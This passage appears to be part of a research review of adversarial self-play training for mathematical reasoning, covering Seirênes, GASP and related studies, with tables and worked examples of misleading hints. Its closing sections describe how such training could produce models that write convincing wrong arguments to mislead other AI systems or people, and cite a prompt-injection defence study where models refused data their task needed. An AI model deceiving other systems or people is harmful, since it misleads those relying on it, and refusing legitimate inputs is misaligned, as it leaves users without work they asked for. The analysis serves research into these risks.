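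Self-play methods in which one role sets the tasks provide stronger evidence for training the opponent. In *Search Self-play*, training both the question writer and the solver produced a higher average score than training either alone. In *Skill Self-Play* (2026), freezing the task writer lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score by 2.1 points, and also freezing the copy of the solver used to test new tasks lowered it by 3.2 points in total. *MARSHAL* (2025) reports that models trained on games against a fixed opponent overfit to that opponent.

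In all three, the opponent supplies either the task or the other side of a game, so freezing it removes much of the variety in training. Freezing the adversary should do less damage in Seirênes, because it would still have its mathematics problems and its clean training.

### GASP with a frozen adversary and with GPT-5

Li and colleagues tested two alternatives to GASP's learned adversary. One switched off the adversary's updates, and the other used GPT-5 to insert the errors. The table shows recoverability on the full GSM8K benchmark, averaged over three training runs.

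| Model | Before training | Frozen adversary | GPT-5 as adversary | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.8 | 30.8 | 74.2 | 78.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 10.2 | 23.1 | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.9 | 33.2 | 78.0 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2 | 40.2 | 83.0 | 85.7 |

With Qwen3-4B as the adversary, learning raised the result from 33.2% to 81.2%, but GPT-5 reached 78.0% without learning during training. The adversary's effectiveness therefore matters more in GASP than whether it keeps learning. The learned adversary still leads by 2.7 to 4.7 points, which is more than the variation between training runs, so continued learning may help a little.

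GPT-5 also wrote the errors used in the test, which probably favours the model trained against GPT-5. But the pattern was the same in error diagnosis, where GPT-5 didn't plant the errors. Qwen3-4B scored 22.4% after training with the frozen adversary, 56.0% with GPT-5 and 59.3% with the learned adversary. The differences were smaller on reworded questions, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 52.0%, 63.9% and 64.8%, in the same order.

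A learning adversary wasn't enough by itself either. Without repair guidance, Qwen3-4B reached only 28.5% recoverability, less than with the frozen adversary.

Li and colleagues do not make clear what the frozen adversary did. They describe the run both as having no adversary updates and as using "fixed corruptions". If the adversary wrote its errors once and the run reused them, the poor result could come from repetition. If a frozen model wrote new errors each time, badly written errors are the more likely cause. If they only switched off the adversary's own updates, its weights would still have changed through the reasoner's training.

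### Why did GPT-5 nearly suffice when Gemini's hints did not?

One possible explanation is that GPT-5 had to plant a new error each time in GASP, because each case starts from a solution that the current model has just written. In Seirênes, Gemini wrote its hints before training and the model saw them repeatedly. Having Gemini write new hints every round would test this explanation directly.

The two outside models also had different jobs. GPT-5 altered a correct passage, whereas the adversary in Seirênes must write a hint without seeing a solution. The small gaps with Gemini's hints suggest that many of them did little harm.

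The tests also differ. The Seirênes comparison measures accuracy on ordinary problems with no hints. The GASP comparison of adversaries omits this and measures recoverability, the skill that GASP trains. An outside adversary could therefore be nearly as good for teaching a model to repair errors but worse for improving its mathematics in general.

### A null result in legal argument

The main contrary result comes from law. Miseong Shawn Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, trained a model to write legal arguments, with and without a live opponent. The opponent was a frozen copy of the model, periodically replaced with a newer one. It wrote a rebuttal to each argument, and a program checked the legal authorities both sides cited. The model earned a "survival" reward if its argument withstood the rebuttal based on verified citations.

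The control run used the same curriculum and similar computation but had no opponent or survival reward. Both runs could therefore benefit from difficult cases, and the comparison isolated the live contest. Kim found no reliable benefit in any of the tests:

| Test | Result for the run with an opponent |
|---|---|
| Main score on held-out cases | Small difference, not significant |
| Repeat with two random seeds | F₁ higher by 0.0042 and 0.0068, neither significant |
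| Score kept after an attack, 18 cases | About 29% higher |
| The same test, expanded to 29 cases | 0.051, against 0.058 for the control |
| Blind comparison of arguments | 28 wins, 29 losses, 9 ties |
| Blind comparison after training with a stronger opponent | 32 wins, 32 losses, 2 ties |

(F₁ here combines how many of the right authorities an argument cites with how many of its citations are right.)

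The 29% advantage disappeared when Kim added 11 cases. The two models tied on 28 of the 29 cases in the larger set, so the test could hardly detect an advantage for either model.

Kim also found a fault in the survival measure, which scored an argument by its overlap with a list of correct authorities. A good opposing lawyer cites law that supports the other side, but the measure was based on the assumption that a strong opponent would attack using the same authorities. The rebuttal therefore had almost no effect on the score, which in effect measured how many correct authorities the model recalled.

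This fault weakens the null result as well as the early success. If the rebuttals barely affected the reward, training gave the model little incentive to learn from them, and the two training runs were more alike than intended. Kim switched to blind comparisons for the final evaluation, which avoid the faulty measure, but the reward used in training was still flawed.

Kim ran the follow-up to rule out a weak opponent as the explanation. Each round, Kim replaced the opponent with the latest version of the model, and the number of its citations that passed the check rose from 56 to 62. Kim concludes from the even result that a weak opponent was not the explanation. That conclusion is too strong, because a better opponent would make little difference if the reward still ignored what the opponent cited.

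The samples are also small, as Kim acknowledges. The 95% confidence interval for the true win rate is roughly 36% to 62% for 28 wins in 57 comparisons, leaving out ties, and about 38% to 62% for 32 wins in 64. Both tests could have missed a useful improvement, or some harm, from a live opponent.

The task also differs greatly from the one in Seirênes. A legal argument has no single correct answer for a verifier to check, and the opponent responds after the model has written its argument. In Seirênes, the misleading text comes first, and the reasoner's reward depends on reaching a known answer despite it. Kim's result is a good reason to run a noncompetitive control in mathematics, but it doesn't predict what that control would show.

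Kim cites a companion coding study, *Compete Then Collaborate* (Kim, 2026), as further evidence that the benefit comes from checkable tasks rather than competition. The competition in that study is a ranking of four commercial models as teachers, and the student model never faces an opponent. The student solved 4 of 68 test problems before training, 2 after imitating the teachers' solutions, and 5 or 6 at different points during reinforcement learning with automatic tests. The study compares imitation with reinforcement learning on very few problems and doesn't test whether an adversary helps.

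### Controls still missing

The most important addition to Seirênes would be a run with neutral hints. These could be true but unhelpful remarks about the problem, with the same length as the adversary's hints and the same notice that they may not help. If this run performed as well as the one with static misleading hints, variety or the presence of extra text would explain the gain from static hints.

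Another useful run would keep the adversary's prompt and have the current model write new hints every round, but remove the adversary loss. The hint writer would still change along with the reasoner, as it does in SAGE, but training wouldn't reward it for causing failures. Comparing this run with full Seirênes would show what the adversary's reward adds.

Training a hint writer that keeps learning but tries to help would test whether the hints need to be misleading at all. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already trains such a writer alongside the reasoner, adjusting its hints to the reasoner's latest failures. Running that method on the same problems as Seirênes, with the same number of rollouts, would compare helpful and misleading hints while both kept adapting.

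Researchers could freeze the adversary from the end of a Seirênes run and use it to write hints for a fresh copy of the original model. If that copy learned to reason as well as one trained against an adversary that was still learning, the adversary would need to be good but wouldn't need to keep learning. If it did worse, the order of the adversary's tricks, or how well they match the reasoner's current weaknesses, would matter too. The same test in GASP would show whether its frozen adversary failed because it stopped learning or because it had never learned to write effective errors.

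## What misleading hints does the model write, and does it resist those of others?

Zhang and colleagues found that hints from the trained 4-billion-parameter model typically begin with a true or familiar step, then make a leap that nothing in the problem justifies. In geometry, the leap is often from equal areas or angles in one part of a figure to symmetry of the whole figure. In algebra, it is often an invalid cancellation or a bound that no values reach. In counting and number theory, the hints tend to replace case-by-case work with the assumption that all cases behave alike.

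| Problem | The hint's leap | Why it fails | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers 1 to 6 go on a die in order, each on whichever face lands on top. If 2, 4 and 6 are visible at the end, how likely is exactly one blank face? | The odd stickers are all equally likely to end up covered | Five later stickers could land on sticker 1, but only one could land on sticker 5 | 9/20 |
| Let a ∘ b be a − b if a is odd and b is even, and a + b otherwise. How many sequences of positive integers add up to 12 but give 0 under ∘, working from left to right? | A valid sequence has as many odd terms as even ones | (1, 6, 5) is valid, with two odd terms and one even | 157 |
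| A polynomial Q has integer coefficients, leading coefficient 64 and constant term −486. Its values at integers include an infinite geometric progression. What is Q(5)? | Q is quadratic | Q has degree 5: it is 2(2x − 3)⁵ | 33,614 |

On the polynomial problem, the trained model tried several quadratics and found that their values didn't form a geometric progression. It still settled on a quadratic and answered 154.

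Zhang and colleagues say that the adversary converges on half-true hints as a strategy. But its prompt already asks for such hints, and the paper shows no examples from before training, so their form may come from the prompt rather than from training. The trained adversary's hints did more damage than static ones, which is evidence that training changed them.

Six of the ten published example hints propose a specific answer, although the prompt forbids this. All six answers are wrong or incomplete, and a solver can copy one without following the argument for it.

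The published responses are useful illustrations but not exact transcripts. Zhang and colleagues reformatted them for readability, and the response to the powers-of-2 hint includes "the model judged the case analysis complete", which reads like an editor's comment.

The caption of one example also labels a response as misled, but the response's mistake has no clear connection to the hint. The problem asks how many numbers below 1,000 keep their value when read in the smallest base that allows their digits. The hint suggests counting numbers made only of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The model called the hint incorrect and correctly counted the 271 numbers that contain a 9. It then left out the numbers 1 to 8, which also qualify, and it may make the same mistake without a hint.

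### A trap with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

Another problem asks for the smallest value of x² + 16y² when 3x + 4y = 10. The hint recommends the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is a good choice. For any numbers p, q, u and v,

$$(pu+qv)^2\le(p^2+q^2)(u^2+v^2)$$

and if p and q aren't zero, the two sides are equal only when u/p = v/q.

The expression to minimise is x² + (4y)², so u is x and v is 4y. To make pu + qv equal to 3x + 4y, p must be 3 and q must be 1, because v already contains the 4. This gives

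$$100=(3x+4y)^2\le(3^2+1^2)(x^2+16y^2)=10\,(x^2+16y^2)$$

so x² + 16y² is at least 10. The two sides are equal when x/3 = 4y, or x = 12y. Together with 3x + 4y = 10, this gives x = 3 and y = 1/4, where x² + 16y² is exactly 10. The minimum is therefore 10.

The hint uses 3² + 4² = 25 instead, which counts the 4 twice. The resulting inequality is still true, because 25 is larger than 10, but it shows only that x² + 16y² is at least 4. No allowed values of x and y reach 4, so 4 is not the minimum.

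The hint then takes x/3 = 4y/4, or x = 3y, as the condition for equality. That condition would be right if the problem fixed the value of 3x + 16y. With 3x + 4y = 10, it gives x = 30/13 and y = 10/13, so

$$x^2+16y^2=\frac{900+1600}{169}=\frac{2500}{169}\approx14.8$$

A solver should notice this error. If the two sides were equal at this point, the value would be 4, not 14.8. The minimum also cannot be 14.8, because setting y to 0 gives about 11.1.

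Gemini 3 Flash solved the problem correctly without the hint, by substituting for x. With the hint, it reached 2500/169 and then falsely wrote that this equals 4, to match a bound it had derived from the hint's inequality. The number 4 does not appear in the hint.

### Do the hints mislead other models?

To test whether the hints mislead other models, Zhang and colleagues had the trained adversary write one hint for each problem in seven benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash then answered each problem three times with the hint and three times without it.

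| Benchmark | GPT-5.1, clean | GPT-5.1, with hint | Gemini 3 Flash, clean | Gemini 3 Flash, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 90.0 | 84.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2026 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| IMO-Bench | 15.3 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 54.3 |
| MATH-Perturb, hard edits | 65.2 | 60.6 | 82.6 | 80.0 |
| Minerva Math | 21.3 | 19.9 | 43.8 | 42.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.2 | 49.2 | 81.8 | 81.2 |
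| Average | 39.6 | 35.7 | 78.4 | 73.2 |

The average fell by 3.9 points for GPT-5.1 and by 5.2 points for Gemini. All 14 scores fell, which would be very unlikely if the hints had no effect. The individual AIME results are noisy, since a 10-point drop is only three problems. Gemini's drop of 12.9 points on the much larger IMO-Bench is more reliable.

GPT-5.1 probably ran with little or no extended reasoning, so its results are weak evidence of what it can do at full strength. It scored 43.3% on AIME 2026 without hints, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a far smaller model, scored 56.8% before any Seirênes training. GPT-5.1's three answers to each problem may also have been nearly identical, because each of its six AIME scores corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30. If the three answers were independent, that would happen by chance only about once in 700 times.

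The test has no neutral hints, so part of each drop may come from adding any text. It also has no hints from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, which would show whether training made the hints better at misleading other models or whether the adversary's prompt alone was enough to mislead them as much.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the outside models reach wrong answers by reasoning from the hints' flawed premises. Of the four published Gemini failures, only the Cauchy–Schwarz case clearly fits this. In the subset and coin problems discussed earlier, Gemini had a right answer but replaced it with the hint's.

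The remaining example is a guessing game with 1,000 possibilities, where each question has at most 28 answers. Gemini showed that two questions can distinguish at most 28² = 784 possibilities, so at least three are necessary. It then gave two as its final answer and wrote that similar competition problems often have that answer. In these three cases, Gemini's mathematics was sound, but its final answer contradicted it.

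Both outside models date from 2025. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with different misleading hints in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. Their benchmark, MIST, has four versions of each of its 1,000 questions, with either no added context or context that is misleading, correct or irrelevant. The misleading context points to a plausible wrong answer, for example in a supposed answer key or lecture note. It lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 86.1% for GPT-5.5, from 96.0% to 84.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 96.9% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

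Among questions GPT-5.5 answered correctly without context, misleading text led it to a wrong answer on 26.4% of yes-or-no questions but only 0.7% of numerical ones. Newer models may therefore resist misleading hints in mathematics well when they can calculate the answer themselves. This is still uncertain for hard problems, because MIST's mathematics is mostly easier than the Olympiad problems on which Gemini 3 Flash lost the most.

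### Does the trained model resist other disturbances?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct model copes with disturbances unlike the hints it was trained on. One test used MATH-Perturb, which alters the problems themselves. In the other three, Gemini 3 Flash wrote irrelevant text to add to grade-school word problems (GSMIR), academic exam questions (MMLU) and elementary science questions (OpenBookQA). Higher accuracy is better, as is a smaller loss from the added text.

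| | Before training | Seirênes | SAGE | InT | Scaf-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Perturb accuracy | 83.9 | 88.2 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| Loss on GSMIR | 2.96 | 3.05 | 4.34 | 7.39 | 3.57 |
| Loss on MMLU | 9.39 | 4.91 | 7.54 | 8.25 | 9.12 |
| Loss on OpenBookQA | 19.03 | 16.21 | 19.62 | 17.92 | 19.03 |
| Average loss | 10.46 | 8.06 | 10.50 | 11.19 | 10.57 |

The MMLU result is the most encouraging, because the loss fell by almost half on questions that are mostly outside mathematics, with distracting text from a different model. The loss on GSMIR didn't fall, even though its word problems are the closest of the three to the training material. It was small to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

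The gain on MATH-Perturb seems to come more from better mathematics than from better resistance to being misled. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on problems edited so that the original method still works and by 5.2 points on problems edited so that it fails. The gap shrank only from 20.0 to 18.3 points, or by about five problems out of 279.

The comparison doesn't include a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), so it can't show that Seirênes makes a model more robust than ordinary RL does. Ordinary RL could account for some of the improvement, since Li and Goyal found that it can teach models to recover from interruptions. Zhang and colleagues had already trained this model with two ordinary RL methods, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, for their main comparison, so they could have tested those versions here too.

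They also point out that the three methods that train with helpful hints lose more on average than the untrained model, and suggest that such training may make a model too trusting. The evidence for this is weak. SAGE and Scaf-GRPO lose only 0.04 and 0.11 more than the untrained model, and InT's average is larger only because of GSMIR. On the other two tests, InT lost less than the untrained model.

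None of these tests uses another model's arguments for a wrong answer, which would most closely match the training. Li and colleagues did test GASP against an outside model's errors, and recoverability rose sharply. A similar test for Seirênes would give the model misleading hints from several other models before and after training.

Such a test should also include an untrained model with a simple warning in its prompt, because a warning alone can work well. On MIST, warning Qwen3-4B that outside context might be unreliable raised its accuracy with misleading context from 62.5% to 80.2%. The best training method that Sun and colleagues tested on all four conditions reached 80.7% and avoided the small loss of accuracy on clean questions that came with the warning.

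However, warnings don't stop misleading hints from influencing models. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) measures how far a hint shifts a model toward the suggested answer, depending on the hint's stated source. When told that the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", a Qwen model and a Gemma model still shifted toward its answer by about 0.44 log-odds on average. A shift of this size would raise the probability of giving that answer from 10% to about 15%. Hints attributed to a dog produced average shifts of at least 2 log-odds, enough to raise 10% to about 45%.

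### Could the model learn to distrust good context?

A model that ignored all added text would do well on every Seirênes robustness test. Detecting this requires a test with correct hints or documents that the model needs, and neither Seirênes nor GASP reports one.

Seirênes could train the model to reject correct hints as well as misleading ones. Every hint in its training is meant to mislead, and many propose a wrong answer, so the model could earn rewards by rejecting whatever answer a hint proposes. The clean part of training doesn't discourage this, because its prompts contain no hints.

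Sun and colleagues ran a more direct test with a different training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two responses to the same prompt. In their test, the preferred response was correct and the other followed the misleading context. One version trained only on prompts with misleading context, while another, called SCOPE, trained equally on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives accuracy on MIST.

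| Model | Training | No context | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 |
| | Misleading only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 |
| | All four | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 |
| | Misleading only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 |
| | All four | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 |

Before training, correct context raised Llama's accuracy by 9.0 points. After Llama was trained on misleading context alone, correct context lowered its accuracy by 14.5 points, from about 71% without context to 56.4%. If Llama had learned to ignore context, its accuracy would have stayed at about 71%, so the drop suggests that it had learned to reject the answer that the context supported.

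Qwen3-4B showed no such effect. Its accuracy with correct context fell by 2.7 points, but its accuracy without context fell by almost the same amount, so correct context helped about as much as before. Training on all four kinds of prompt avoided the damage in both models and made them about as resistant to misleading context. Sun and colleagues used a single random seed, so the size of the difference between Llama and Qwen is uncertain.

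It's hard to say which result better predicts what Seirênes would do. It uses Qwen models, and its clean training should protect accuracy on problems without hints. Seirênes also rewards correct answers without directly penalising agreement with the hint, whereas the rejected response in DPO always agrees with the misleading context. But Kim and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning on wrong openings benefited less from correct ones, so reinforcement learning can produce distrust too.

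AI agents can have the same problem with documents. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist malicious instructions hidden in retrieved data. In some of the failures they inspected, a model refused to use data that the user's task required, even when the data contained no attack. The overall drop in performance was small. Out of 97 tasks without attacks, the Qwen model completed one fewer after training and the Llama model three fewer.

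In one published Seirênes response, the model separates good advice from bad. The problem involves a triangle with AB = 200 and AC = 225, where the bisector of angle A meets BC at D. The task is to find the sum of all lengths of BC for which certain segments have positive whole-number lengths. The hint correctly gives the ratio in which D divides BC as 8 to 9, but wrongly gives 425 as the only possible length of BC. The triangle would then be flat, because 200 + 225 = 425. The model kept the ratio, rejected the claim about 425, and found the four possible lengths, 85, 170, 255 and 340, which add up to 850. This example shows that training hasn't made the model reject every hint outright, though not how often it separates good advice from bad.

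Adding correct hints to Seirênes, similar to the feedback from the helpful critic in the Critic-Discernment Game, could prevent excessive distrust. Some of these hints would have to be for problems the model can't solve without them, because otherwise it could still ignore all hints.

### Could someone misuse the adversary?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the adversary's ability to write convincing wrong arguments to mislead other reasoning systems. They leave methods for controlled release and filtering to future work. Li and colleagues, who train a similar ability in GASP, foresee no specific harms beyond those of machine learning in general.

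The concern is realistic, since a small open model's hints lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model. It is less clear how much the training adds to the risk, because anyone can already prompt an existing model to write misleading hints.

Misleading hints for competition problems are unlikely to do much harm, but the training method could be more dangerous in fields such as medicine, where false claims are harder for models to check. The method needs only questions with known answers and a model to test the hints on, which can be different from the model that writes them. An attacker could therefore reward a model for writing hints that mislead a particular commercial model.

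Because both roles share the same weights, the trained model might also mislead people without being told to. Zhang and colleagues report no test for this, and the model's higher scores on clean problems don't show whether its explanations are honest or its advice is good.

Researchers could ask the model for helpful hints before and after Seirênes training, then measure how much each set raises a separate model's success rate. If the hints helped less after training, the model might have learned to mislead even when asked to help, or it might have become worse at writing hints. People would need to read the hints to tell which.
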